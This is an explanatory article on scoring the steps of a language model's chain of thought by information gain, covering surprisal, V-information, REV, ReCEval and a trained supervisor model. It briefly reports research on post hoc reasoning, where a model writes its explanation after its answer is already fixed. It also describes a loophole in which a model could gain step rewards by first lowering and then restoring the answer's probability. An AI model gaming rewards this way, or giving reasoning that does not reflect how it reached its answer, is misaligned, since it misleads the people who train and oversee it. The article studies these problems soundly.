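# Information-gain scores for the steps of a chain of thought

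## What does it mean for a reasoning step to give information about the answer?

Large language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. When a question is difficult, a model often writes out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Information-gain scores are a way to find out which parts of the chain mattered. Researchers divide the chain into steps, such as sentences or lines, and score each step by the change it makes in the probability of an answer. They have used these scores to look for errors, to decide when a model can stop reasoning, and to train models to reason more briefly.

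A prefix is the question plus all the steps up to some point. The target answer is the answer whose probability the score tracks, either the correct answer or the final answer of the model that wrote the reasoning. The scorer is the model that supplies the probabilities, which can be the same model that wrote the reasoning or a different one.

### Cutting the reasoning short

A model partway through its reasoning has not answered yet, so there is no answer probability to read. Researchers usually cut the chain after some step, append a short prompt that asks for an immediate answer, and record this forced answer or the probabilities of the candidate answers.

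The practice goes back to the early answering experiment in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Lanham, Chen and colleagues wanted to know how much reasoning is post hoc, meaning that the model produces it after its conclusion is already fixed. They gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains for each question. The chains averaged four sentences. They cut each chain after every sentence, beginning with an empty chain, and each time asked the model for the most likely answer and recorded the next-token probability of each option.

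They reported how often the cut chain led to the same answer as the whole one. On three sets of school science questions (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA), the chain changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the chain changed it more than 60% of the time. Surprisingly, how much the answer depended on the chain had little to do with whether the reasoning helped. On LogiQA, which draws logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, the chain raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet LogiQA ranked second of the eight sets in how much the answer depended on the chain.

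Counting matches is a coarse way to evaluate a forced answer. Suppose a sentence raises the probability of the correct option from 5% to 40% while a wrong option stays at 45%. The top answer doesn't change, so the match count doesn't either, even though the correct option is now eight times as likely. Information-gain scores capture this change because they use the probabilities.

Later papers adapt the interruption to reasoning models, which write a long chain in a separate thinking section. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) credits Lanham and colleagues with the idea and adds the marker that closes the thinking section before the answer prompt. Repeating this after every step gives a trajectory of answers, starting with the model's answer before any reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also tracks the model's confidence at each sentence. The model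 has no guess if its confidence is below a threshold. Otherwise, it has either a guess that it will later drop or its final answer.

For multiple-choice questions, the prompt can be very short. *STEP* (2026) appends only "Final Answer:" and treats the distribution over the next token as the model's preference among the options given the reasoning so far. This assumption is reasonable but not certain, since the model would have kept reasoning without the prompt.

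### Surprisal, entropy and mutual information

The scores are based on surprisal, a quantity from information theory. The surprisal of an outcome with probability p is −log p. An outcome that is certain has surprisal zero, and less likely outcomes have more. Base-2 logarithms give surprisal in bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so an outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with probability 1/16 has 4 bits. Natural logarithms give nats, and 1 bit is about 0.693 nats.

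In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) chose a logarithmic measure of information partly because it matches the way engineers count equipment. A relay is a switch with two positions, so three relays have eight possible settings between them, and a fourth relay raises this to sixteen. The base-2 logarithm of the number of settings only goes from 3 to 4, in step with the number of relays. Logarithms suit reasoning steps for much the same reason. Each step multiplies the probability of an answer by some factor, and taking logarithms turns these factors into amounts that add.

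Entropy is average surprisal:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

*Mutual information* (Latham and Roudi, 2009) explains entropy in terms of yes/no questions. If someone identifies Y by asking the best possible yes/no questions, the average number needed is between H(Y) and H(Y) + 1, where H(Y) is the entropy of Y in bits. For example, sixteen equally likely answers have an entropy of 4 bits, and four well-chosen questions are enough to identify the correct one.

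Now let the guesser observe something else first, X. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains on average, and mutual information is the reduction:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

This quantity is also the average of log [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] over all pairs of outcomes. The ratio compares how often x and y occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Latham and Roudi point out that the average can never be negative and is zero only when X and Y are independent.

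The individual log ratios inside that average can be negative. Each is the pointwise mutual information of one particular pair of outcomes. *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) applied this formula, which came from the information theorist Robert Fano, to words in news text. "Set" followed by "up" scored 7.3 bits, while "set" followed by "about" scored −0.6 because that pair appeared less often than would be expected by chance.

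### The gain from one step

Pointwise mutual information has an equivalent form, log [p(y|x) / p(y)], which is how far seeing x raises the log-probability of y. Put a reasoning step in the place of x and the target answer in the place of y, hold the earlier reasoning fixed, and the result is the step information gain:

gain of a step = log p(answer | prefix with the step) − log p(answer | prefix without it)

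Equivalently, the gain is the surprisal of the answer before the step minus its surprisal after. The gain is positive if the answer became more probable, zero if its probability did not change, and negative if it became less probable.

In an invented example, a shop sells pens at 3 dollars each and takes 20% off any order of more than ten pens. The question is how much twelve pens cost, and the correct answer is 28.80 dollars. A scorer gives this answer a probability of 1/16 before any reasoning, and the chain then runs as follows.

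| Step | Probability of the correct answer afterwards | Surprisal afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no reasoning yet) | 1/16 | 4 bits | |
| 1. Twelve pens at 3 dollars each come to 36 dollars. | 1/4 | 2 bits | +2 bits |
| 2. So the price before any discount is 36 dollars. | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| 3. The discount covers only the two pens beyond ten. | 1/8 | 3 bits | −1 bit |
| 4. No, it covers the whole order, so the price is 80% of 36 dollars. | 1/2 | 1 bit | +2 bits |

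The useful calculation earns 2 bits, the restatement nothing, the misleading remark loses a bit, and the correction earns 2. Together that makes 3 bits, which is exactly the drop in surprisal from 4 bits to 1. This always works. Write p₀ for the probability before any reasoning and p₁, p₂ and so on for the probabilities after each step. The sum of the gains is

(log p₁ − log p₀) + (log p₂ − log p₁) + … + (log pₙ − log pₙ₋₁) = log pₙ − log p₀

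because every term in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The steps divide up the total change with nothing left over.

Because the score is logarithmic, steps 1 and 4 both get 2 bits for multiplying the probability by four, although step 1 added less than 19 percentage points and step 4 added 37.5. The probability cannot exceed 1, so a chain that starts at 1/16 can gain at most 4 bits in total, and one that starts at 90% can gain only about 0.15 bits. A single bad step, however, can lose any number of bits.

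Step 4, the correction, scored 2 bits, but one of them only recovered what step 3 had lost. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a loophole when the scores serve as training rewards, since a model could gain reward by first lowering the probability of the answer and then restoring it. Its remedy is to track the highest log-probability so far and reward a step only for the amount by which it exceeds that value. On the pen problem, the four steps would then score 2, 0, 0 and 1 bits. The total is still 3 because this chain ends at its highest log-probability. The change seems sensible for a training reward, but it removes the most useful number in the table for finding mistakes, which is step 3's negative score. The misleading remark now scores the same as the harmless restatement.

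### Why a single gain can be negative

Step 3 can score −1 bit even though mutual information cannot be negative, because the score is the gain for one chain on one problem, while mutual information is an average over many. In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024) show that, across a whole set of problems, the average log-probability of the correct answer after a step minus the average before it equals a conditional mutual information, which is the extra information the step carries about the answer given what came earlier. The identity requires that the state after the step keep whatever the earlier state revealed about the answer, which a growing prefix does automatically. For one problem and one chain, they use the unaveraged difference, which they call sample-wise information gain, and they expect it to be zero or below where the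 step is wrong.

It matters a good deal what the gain is averaged over. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives a small example as part of an argument about entropy reduction, a rival score that measures uncertainty over all the candidate answers. Two answers each start with probability 0.5, and the model then writes one of two equally likely tokens. The first token raises the correct answer's probability to 0.9, and the second lowers it to 0.1. The gains toward the correct answer are log₂ 1.8, or about +0.85 bits, and log₂ 0.2, or about −2.32 bits. Their average over everything the model might write is about −0.74 bits.

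This case is consistent with the theorem because it holds the correct answer fixed while the reasoning varies, whereas mutual information also averages over answers, weighting each by its probability given the reasoning. After the first token, that average is 0.9 times a gain of 0.85 bits minus 0.1 times a loss of 2.32 bits, or +0.53 bits. By symmetry, the second token gives the same. The guarantee therefore applies to a population of questions for which the scorer's probabilities are right, meaning, for example, that answers given a probability of 0.1 are correct a tenth of the time. It does not apply to a single question with one correct answer, or to a scorer with badly wrong probabilities, whose average gain can be negative even across a large dataset.

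Even good reasoning can contain steps without a positive gain. *ReCEval* (2023), a method for evaluating reasoning chains, found positive gains at every step in 72% of good human-written chains, compared with 38% of chains with uninformative steps.

### What someone must choose before there is a score

A step's information gain is defined only relative to a scorer, a target answer, a baseline, an answer format and a segmentation (the rule for dividing the text into steps), and papers differ on all five.

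The score measures how much information a step gives to the model doing the scoring. A sentence may add nothing for the model that wrote the chain, because it had already worked out the point, but help a weaker model a lot. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) mainly has the reasoning model answer from its own cut-off chain, then repeats the measurement with an outside model, GPT-4o mini, told to rely only on the reasoning provided. Ton and colleagues instead train a separate model to do the scoring.

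Ton and colleagues measure information about the correct answer, while *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* examines when the model settles on its own final answer, right or wrong. These targets are the same when the model's final answer is correct. If the pen chain had stopped after step 3 and the model had answered 34.80 dollars, applying the discount to only two pens, step 3 would still score −1 bit toward the correct answer, but very likely a positive gain toward the model's own. Neither target measures whether a step is logically sound. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) distinguishes a step's validity (freedom from error) from its utility (its contribution to reaching the correct answer), and step information gain measures utility.

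The definition above uses the same prefix without the step as its baseline, but there are other baselines. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* also deletes one step from a chain and has the model answer again, which tests whether the remaining steps are enough. *IG-Search* (2026), which rewards a model for useful web or document searches, compares the probability of the correct answer given the retrieved documents with its average given random documents. Comparing with irrelevant text instead of no text is sensible if any extra material might shift the probabilities. With these baselines, the scores of the steps no longer have to add up to the total change.

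The answer format includes both the prompt and the way the scorer reads the reply. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) chose the prompts that most often made its models answer immediately with one of four option letters, and recorded a letter only if it was among the 20 most likely next tokens. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) averages the log-probability over those tokens, as *IG-Search* does, so it measures gain per token.

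A chain of thought can be split into steps by line, as in *STEP*, where the prompt tells the model to write one step per line, or by sentence, paragraph or fixed number of tokens. Because gains add, combining steps can hide a misleading one. If steps 3 and 4 of the pen problem are treated as one step, for example, the score is +1 bit, which doesn't show that part of the step was misleading.

### Other quantities with the same name

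Papers in this literature define "information gain" differently, and the differences can reverse a conclusion. *Think or Not?* (2025) uses "InfoGain" to mean entropy reduction and defines a separate "targeted" gain for the correct answer. The printed formula for targeted gain puts the earlier probability over the later one, so taken literally it gives a negative score to a step that makes the correct answer more likely.

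*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) measures the change in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. For a single-token answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability. If the answer to the pen problem were one token, its perplexity would be 16, 4, 4, 8 and 2 in turn. The useful calculation would lower it by 12 and the correction by only 6, although each step gains 2 bits.

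The most confusing use of the term "information gain" is in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which defines it as H(C) − H(C|Q), where C is the chain of thought and Q the question. This measures how much the question reduces uncertainty about the reasoning, and does not involve the answer. Li and colleagues interpret a large value as a sign that the chain takes much from the question and adds little of its own. In their tests on nine datasets, mathematical problems had the lowest values and commonsense questions the highest, while the chain of thought improved accuracy most on mathematics and least on commonsense. A reader who mistook these values for the information that steps give about the answer would wrongly conclude that reasoning helps least on mathematics.

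## How did researchers first measure the information in a written reasoning step?

The pen problem contains everything needed to work out its answer. The question therefore leaves no uncertainty in Shannon's sense, and the entropy of the answer given the question is zero. Entropy cannot be negative, so no reasoning step can lower it. Given the question, a correct calculation and a remark about the weather both carry zero bits of mutual information about the answer.

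In most mathematics and logic problems, the answer follows from the question, but writing out the calculation still helps a model find it. Shannon's definition of information doesn't count this help because it puts no limit on computation, so anything that follows from the question is treated as already available, however long it would take to work out. Questions that depend on outside facts are a partial exception, since a step can add a fact that the question lacks.

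### Information that a limited model can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, used intercepted messages to illustrate the problem with mutual information. An encrypted message and its decrypted text have the same mutual information with an opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could turn one into the other. But the decrypted text is much more useful to anyone with limited computing power. They proposed replacing mutual information with predictive V-information, which counts only the information that a chosen set of models can use.

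They call this set, V, the predictive family. Each model f in it takes an input x, or an empty input ∅, and returns a probability for every outcome y. The V-entropy is the lowest average surprisal that the models in the family can reach:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[∅](y)]

Here E is the average over a population of examples and "inf" means the lowest attainable value. V-information is the drop from one to the other:

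I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, these formulas become Shannon's. For any smaller family, Xu and colleagues require a condition called optional ignorance. If a model in the family can make a certain prediction, the family must also contain a model that makes that prediction for every input. A predictor can then ignore X when X doesn't help, so V-information is never negative.

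An invented example shows the difference from Shannon's measure. A question gives the results of three fair coin flips and asks whether the number of heads is odd or even. The models in the family can use only two items from the text at once. With any two of the flips, a model still has to make a 50-50 guess, so the V-entropy is 1 bit. The reasoning then adds the step "The first two coins show an even number of heads." A model can combine this step with the third flip and be right every time. The V-entropy falls to zero, so the step supplies 1 bit, although its Shannon information is zero because the three flips already determined the answer.

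The same sentence scores zero for models that can use three items, since they can answer without it. It also scores zero for models that can use only one item, because they cannot combine it with the third coin. A low score can therefore mean that the scorer can already answer without the step or that it is too weak to use it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) still uses the measure but describes it as observer-relative.

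Xu and colleagues present this as a violation of the data processing inequality, the theorem that no computation on X can increase its mutual information with Y. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the theorem holds for Shannon information but not for V-information.

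### Adding earlier text and scoring single examples

The coin calculation kept the three flips in the input both before and after the new sentence. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supplied the general definition for this case, with B as the text or data already at hand:

I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, X)

The researchers were studying the vectors that a language model computes internally for each word, and wanted to know how much a vector reveals about the word's part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. The usual method scored the vector and the word separately, then subtracted the word's score from the vector's. This fails if the vector encodes only the cases that the word leaves ambiguous. Such a vector scores badly alone, so the result is negative even though the vector supplies the information the word lacks. Putting the word (B) into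 both inputs solves this, because the score for the word alone is then subtracted from the score for the word and vector together.

The correction changed their findings. In ELMo, an early language model, the usual method found 0.04 bits less part-of-speech information in the second layer than in the first, and conditioning on the word cut the gap to 0.02 bits. The correction matters even more for reasoning steps. The sentence about the first two coins leaves the answer a 50-50 guess when read alone, and is informative only when combined with the rest of the text.

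Both definitions average over a population, whereas a step score concerns one step in one chain. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, defined the pointwise version:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

To compute it, they fine-tuned two copies of a language model, which means they continued each copy's training on a particular dataset. One copy, g′, learned to predict the label from the input. The other, g, learned to predict it from an empty string, so it could learn only how common each label is. For each example held out from training, they then took the difference between the log-probabilities that the two copies gave the label. The average of these differences is the V-information of the dataset. As with pointwise mutual information, single values can be negative. In their tests, some of the most negative values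 belonged to mislabeled sentences.

Ethayarajh and colleagues used the measure to find difficult examples. On three language-understanding datasets, examples that the model BERT classified correctly scored 2.5 to 3 bits higher on average than those it got wrong. Different models' scores for the same examples correlated above 0.80 on a dataset of logical relations between sentences, but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on one about grammatical acceptability.

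A pointwise value also depends on the data used to fine-tune the models. "That was great!" can have one value among restaurant reviews and another among film reviews. Similarly, a scorer fitted to short school-science arguments may give a reasoning step quite a different value from one fitted to algebra.

Adding earlier text z to both inputs gives the conditional pointwise form:

PVI(x → y | z) = log g[z, x](y) − log g′[z](y)

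Here g is the copy that receives the extra input x, and g′ is the copy that does not. If z is the prefix, x is a step and y is the target answer, this is the step information gain from the previous section, computed with models fine-tuned for the purpose.

### REV and explanations that only restate the answer

The first application to written reasoning scored each explanation as a whole. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) wanted to penalize explanations that only combine the question and answer into a statement. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the vacuous explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Existing metrics compared a model's accuracy with and without the explanation, and they rated such sentences highly because they contain the answer.

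Chen and colleagues made the vacuous sentence, b, the baseline. For an explanation r and an answer y, the score is

REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

Both g and g′ are copies of T5-large, a language model with 770 million parameters, fine-tuned to produce the correct answer. The researchers trained g on human-written explanations together with the vacuous sentences, and g′ on the vacuous sentences alone. A positive score means that the explanation makes the answer more probable than the vacuous sentence does.

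The scores are harder to interpret because the baseline sentence, b, already states the answer. A model that always extracted the answer from b would give it a probability of 1, and no explanation could score above zero. Scores can be positive only because the fine-tuned model is less than certain of the answer given b, so they partly reflect how imperfectly it extracts the answer from b.

The scores still ranked explanations sensibly. On ECQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, human-written explanations averaged 0.79, and explanations from a model given the correct answer averaged 0.78. When the model also had to choose the answer, its explanations averaged 0.58 if it answered first and 0.56 if it explained first. Crowdworkers who judged 230 examples produced the same order, but the two accuracy-based metrics reversed the last two. Sentences that merely contained the answer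 word scored poorly. For a question about how dogs communicate, the human explanation of "bark" scored 2.11, while the sentence "Bark is covering" scored −4.37.

The most instructive test used chains of thought from GPT-3 and LaMDA, large models of 2022. GPT-3 answered 77% of the commonsense questions correctly and had an average score of 0.92, while LaMDA answered only 59% correctly but averaged 0.99. For both models, right and wrong answers had similar score distributions, and the chains supported whatever answer the model gave. Chen and colleagues therefore advise using the score alongside accuracy, and they note that it doesn't measure whether an explanation is factually true.

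### ReCEval and the gain from a single step

*ReCEval* moved from whole explanations to single steps. Its score for step i is

gain(i) = log g[steps 1 to i](a) − log g[steps 1 to i−1](a)

where a is the answer that the chain arrives at, whether or not it is correct. The model g is again T5-large, fine-tuned to produce the final answer from partial human-written chains. Those training inputs include chains that stop at every point, so one model can supply both terms.

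Unlike the prefix defined earlier, the inputs contain the reasoning steps without the question, so a step that merely copies a fact from the question can count as informative. For Entailment Bank, a set of science questions with human-written proofs, the target is a sentence stating the conclusion. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the target is the question followed by the answer, and the log-probability is averaged over all its tokens, most of which belong to the question. If this definition is taken literally, the GSM8K score largely measures how well the steps predict the wording of the question.

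The main test inserted useless steps into sound Entailment Bank chains, one per chain. Some repeated an intermediate conclusion word for word, some paraphrased a step, and others were true but irrelevant, such as "daylight is when the sun shines" in a chain about hours of daylight. The paper measured detection with Somers' D, which compares every pair of one sound and one altered chain. It is the share of pairs in which the sound chain scores higher minus the share in which it scores lower, so perfect detection gives 1 and guessing gives 0.

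The gain score reached 0.66 for repetitions, 0.68 for paraphrases and 0.67 for irrelevant sentences. If ties are rare, these values mean that the sound chain scored higher in about five pairs out of six. ROSCOE, an earlier set of metrics that relies heavily on sentence similarity, reached 0.83, 0.64 and 0.54 respectively. Checking for similar sentences is therefore the better way to catch verbatim repetition, while information gain is worth using when a useless step is reworded or off topic.

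The gain score was barely better than guessing at detecting false steps. On another version of the dataset, it reached only 0.04 for chains in which someone had negated a statement and 0.10 for chains with swapped information. *ReCEval* has separate measures of correctness, based partly on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and these reached 0.94 and 0.64 on the same errors. The designers expected the two kinds of measure to detect different problems. The gain score's strong results for useless steps are therefore no evidence that it finds mistakes.

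On human-annotated GSM8K chains, where errors occurred naturally and could overlap, the gain score reached 0.55 for redundant steps, slightly ahead of ROSCOE's 0.51. Its correlation with human ratings of overall quality was 0.30.

### Trained and untrained scorers

Many tasks lack the good chains that fine-tuning requires, so *ReCEval* also took the probabilities from language models without further training. The values below are Somers' D for the inserted steps on development data.

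| Scorer | Repetition | Paraphrase | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 XL, no fine-tuning | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| LLaMA-7B, no fine-tuning | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Fine-tuning improved GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, by 0.05 to 0.09. Without fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B, a newer model with about 7 billion parameters, did slightly better than the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL. The table shows that a better general model can make up for the lack of task-specific training, which was useful to know in 2023, when general models were improving fast. It doesn't show that training a scorer is pointless, because the margin is small and there was no fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for comparison.

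A small trial instead prompted GPT-3.5-turbo to give a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the answer was given the steps so far. On 50 chains, this method scored 0.54 to 0.58, against 0.50 to 0.56 for the untrained GPT-2 XL on the same sample. The number a model writes may not match the probabilities it computes, so this result is only weak evidence about how well reading those probabilities directly would work.

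### One step at a time or several together

A step in a sound chain may bring no immediate gain because its content becomes useful only when a later step combines it with something else. *ReCEval* therefore also summed the gains over every run of two or three consecutive steps. The table shows the share of chains in which every such run had a positive total.

| Chain | Single steps | Two steps together | Three steps together |
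|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, unaltered | 72.7% | 87.7% | 92.0% |
| With a repetition | 36.4% | 69.4% | 80.7% |
| With a paraphrase | 35.3% | 70.5% | 81.4% |
| With an irrelevant sentence | 38.6% | 73.4% | 82.8% |

The paper takes the top row as evidence that good chains make steady progress, allowing for a little delay, which seems right. But the altered chains improve much faster as the runs get longer. The gap between sound and altered chains is 34 to 37 percentage points for single steps, 14 to 18 for pairs and only 9 to 11 for triples. As with the merged steps of the pen problem, a useful step can make up for a useless one beside it, so longer runs describe sound reasoning fairly well but are poor for finding the step that contributes nothing.

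The gains of single steps don't reliably separate sound chains from altered ones either. A rule that rejected every chain containing a step with zero or negative gain would discard 27% of the sound chains and still accept more than a third of the altered ones.

The researchers also had to choose how much earlier reasoning to keep in the input. On development data, keeping only the previous two steps gave detection scores of 0.68 to 0.70, compared with 0.63 to 0.65 for keeping all of them, so the main experiments used two. The paper suggests that useful steps stand out more when some of the necessary information is missing. The test's construction probably helped too, because the altered chains repeat a conclusion directly after it first appears in the proof, when the original is usually still in the input. A conclusion repeated ten steps later would look new because the original would have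 been dropped. Truncation also means that the gains no longer sum to the total change, since the input after one step is not the same as the input before the next.

### Scoring a chain by its worst step

To turn step scores into one score for the chain, *ReCEval* takes the minimum:

chain score = min over i of gain(i)

The idea that a chain is only as good as its least informative step comes from ROSCOE. The paper adopts this rule without comparing it with a sum or an average.

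One strength of scoring a chain by its minimum gain is that the score can differ between chains whose gains have the same sum. In the pen problem, the original chain had gains of 2, 0, −1 and 2 bits, so its score is −1. A tidier chain could go straight from the 36 dollars to the correct discount, with gains of 2 and 1 bits and a score of 1. Both chains end with the correct answer at a probability of 1/2, so their gains both sum to 3 bits.

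The rule fails if we cut the original chain off after the misleading third step. The shortened chain also scores −1, although it never recovers. The minimum depends only on the lowest score, so a later correction doesn't change it.

A bigger problem is that the minimum penalizes length even when the reasoning is sound, because a longer chain has more chances for one low score. Suppose that each sound step has a 10% chance of a zero or negative gain, independently of the others. About 73% of three-step chains would then have only positive gains, which is close to the paper's figure for sound chains. The share would fall to 35% for ten steps and about half a percent for fifty. Real gains are not independent, but the share would still fall with length. The rule was tolerable for the short proofs of Entailment Bank but is a bad fit for reasoning models that write hundreds of sentences.

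The paper also tested the scores by using them to choose among 20 chains that FLAN T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, wrote for each GSM8K problem. Taking the model's single most likely output gave 17.3% accuracy. Choosing by information gain gave 18.7%, choosing by correctness 19.6%, and choosing by both 20.5%. The 1.4-point improvement from information gain is weak support for that score and even weaker support for using the minimum step score, since the paper compared no other way of combining the steps. Part of the problem is that the score measures information about the chain's own answer, so a chain that supports a wrong answer well can still be chosen.

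### What later scores kept

These results are from 2022 and 2023, on models far weaker than current ones, so the exact numbers have little bearing on present systems. Researchers still use the same basic subtraction, in which both terms include the same earlier text and only one includes the new step. They also still average the log-probability over the answer's tokens.

Ton and colleagues continued to train a scorer, which they call a supervisor model. Others read probabilities from an existing language model, as had been done with LLaMA-7B. This takes much less compute, but part of the theory no longer applies. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that neural models generally meet the conditions for a predictive family when fine-tuning can change all their parameters. A fixed model is a family with only one member, so there is no other member that ignores a distracting step. The condition called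 optional ignorance then fails, and the average gain can be negative even over a very large set of problems.

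## Can a trained supervisor model find the step where reasoning goes wrong?

Marking the wrong steps in a chain of thought by hand is slow and expensive, but correct final answers are much easier to get. Ton and colleagues try to find faulty steps using only those answers. They train a supervisor model to predict the correct answer, and they reason that every correct step should make this prediction easier, so a step that doesn't is suspect.

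*ReCEval*'s gain score barely detected false steps, which is a reason for doubt. But that score measures information about the answer the chain itself reaches, and a mistake can strongly support a wrong answer. Ton and colleagues measure information about the correct answer, so a mistake that leads away from it should lower their score.

### Tasks that a model has never learned

In this framework, a state is the information available at some point in the reasoning, and a sub-task is an operation that turns one state into the next. For example, when computing z = 2 × (x + y) with x = 12 and y = 13, the starting state holds the two numbers. Addition produces a state that also holds 25, and multiplication then produces one that also holds the answer, 50.

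The framework assumes that every task breaks down into primitive tasks, such as the basic operations of arithmetic. A task is unidentifiable for a model if no combination of the primitive tasks in the model's training data produces it. This can depend on the input. For example, a model may add two-digit numbers well but fail with ten-digit ones.

Two assumptions lead to the main theorem.

- Suppose that two lines of reasoning share their first steps and then split, because one applies an operation that no combination of the other's operations could produce. Given the last state they share, nothing later on one line carries any information about the other.
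- Whatever task a model receives, it carries out some task that it could have assembled from its training, though possibly the wrong one. Doing two tasks in sequence also gives it the same results as doing the combined task.

Now let step k be the first unidentifiable task in a problem. The model cannot carry it out, so it does something else and leaves the correct line of reasoning. By the first assumption, the rest of its chain carries no information about the correct line or about the answer at the end of it. Ton and colleagues write this as

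Y ⊥ Xⱼ | Xⱼ₋₁ for every j ≥ k

where Y is the correct answer and Xⱼ is the model's state after step j. In words, anyone who already has the state before the step learns nothing more about the answer from the state after it. On the pen problem, a model that had never learned percentages could still work out that twelve pens cost 36 dollars, but it would get the discount wrong. According to the theorem, nothing it wrote from then on would give any further information about the correct price.

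The assumption about separate lines of reasoning is hard to accept for real mistakes, which are often close to the correct answer. In one of the paper's examples, x is 51,290 and y is 90,718, and the model had to calculate 3x, 2y and 3x + 2y. It wrote 153,770 for 3x instead of 153,870. It then doubled y correctly, added the two numbers correctly and got 335,206 instead of 335,306. A reader who cannot multiply could still learn nearly all the digits of the correct product from the wrong one.

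### Training the supervisor and subtracting its losses

Training requires questions with correct final answers and the chains that the model under test wrote for them. Ton and colleagues cut each chain before the first step and after every step, then add a separator token and the correct answer to each prefix. A chain of five steps gives six training examples. The supervisor learns to produce the correct answer immediately from every prefix, including prefixes of chains that ended in a wrong answer.

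They then run the supervisor on chains held out from training and record its cross-entropy loss, which here is the surprisal of the correct answer averaged over the answer's tokens. The gain from step j is a subtraction:

gain(j) = loss after step j−1 − loss after step j

Averaging this over many chains gives a score for a sub-task, such as multiplication. To judge a single step, they use the unaveraged value and flag the step as wrong if it falls below a threshold. They choose the threshold that works best on held-out data, so the single-step version appears to need some steps labeled as correct or incorrect.

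### When the average gain is a mutual information

The theorem is about mutual information, while the supervisor only provides probabilities. Ton and colleagues connect the two with the identity mentioned in the first section:

E[log p(Y|Xⱼ)] − E[log p(Y|Xⱼ₋₁)] = I(Y; Xⱼ | Xⱼ₋₁)

The right side can never be negative. The proof replaces p(Y|Xⱼ) with p(Y|Xⱼ, Xⱼ₋₁), which is valid only if the earlier state has nothing to add about the answer once the later one is available. Without this condition, the general result is

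average gain = I(Y; Xⱼ | Xⱼ₋₁) − I(Y; Xⱼ₋₁ | Xⱼ)

where the last term is the information about the answer that the earlier state had and the later state lost. Because the supervisor reads the question and all the steps so far, nothing is lost and the term is zero. A scorer that reads only the last two steps, as *ReCEval*'s did, can lose information, and its average gain can then be negative even if its probabilities are perfect.

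The identity also uses the true probabilities, which no supervisor has. Its average loss is the true conditional entropy plus a penalty for its own errors, so

measured gain = true gain + (penalty before the step − penalty after it)

If a step confuses the supervisor, the penalty rises and the measured gain can be negative although the true one is not.

A prefix that keeps everything includes the question. If the question determines the answer, as it usually does in mathematics, every mutual information term in the identity is zero, whether the step is correct or incorrect. The theorem still holds, but it no longer distinguishes the two. The positive gains that Ton and colleagues measure must come from the supervisor's limits, so they are better understood as V-information.

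The theorem guarantees nothing about V-information, so a step after an error could still help a supervisor, just as the sentence about the first two coins helped a limited predictor. The theorem is a reason to try the method, but the evidence that it works has to come from the experiments.

### Errors that are predictable before they happen

Ton and colleagues compare their score with two methods that also need only final answers. An outcome reward model is a classifier that reads a partial chain and predicts whether the model's final answer will be correct. Math-Shepherd samples several continuations of the partial chain, called rollouts, and scores it by the share that reach the correct final answer. With either method, a sharp fall in the score after a step suggests that the step was wrong.

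Both methods estimate the chance that the model will succeed, and this chance can be low before anything has gone wrong. Suppose a model misapplies the discount whenever an order is larger than ten pens. An outcome reward model can then predict failure from the phrase "twelve pens" alone, so its estimate starts low and can barely fall when the error comes. A supervisor's confidence in the correct answer, 28.80 dollars, should still rise when the chain reaches 36 dollars and stop rising when the model gets the discount wrong.

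The first experiment tests this in a setting where the errors are known exactly. Each problem is a list of five integers, and the solution applies five operations to it, such as swapping neighbors or replacing entries with running totals. Ton and colleagues simulated five language models with a program that generates the chains and introduces the errors. Each simulated model sometimes fails at a different step. In the third model, step 3 fails exactly when one entry of the list exceeds 150 after step 2. In the other four, the error occurs at random with probability one half. The supervisor for each simulated model is a separate copy of GPT-2, an early language model.

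All three methods generally showed a drop at the faulty step for the four models with random errors, but only information gain did for the third model. Among that model's chains with wrong final answers, the gain averaged 0.27 at step 2 and −0.002 at the faulty step 3. The outcome reward model's average probability of success had already fallen from 0.13 after step 1 to almost zero after step 2. Math-Shepherd's share of correct rollouts was zero throughout, because the same simulated model wrote the rollouts and always failed on these lists.

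The table shows how well each method classified individual steps for the third model. The true-positive rate is the share of wrong steps that the method flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of correct steps that it flagged.

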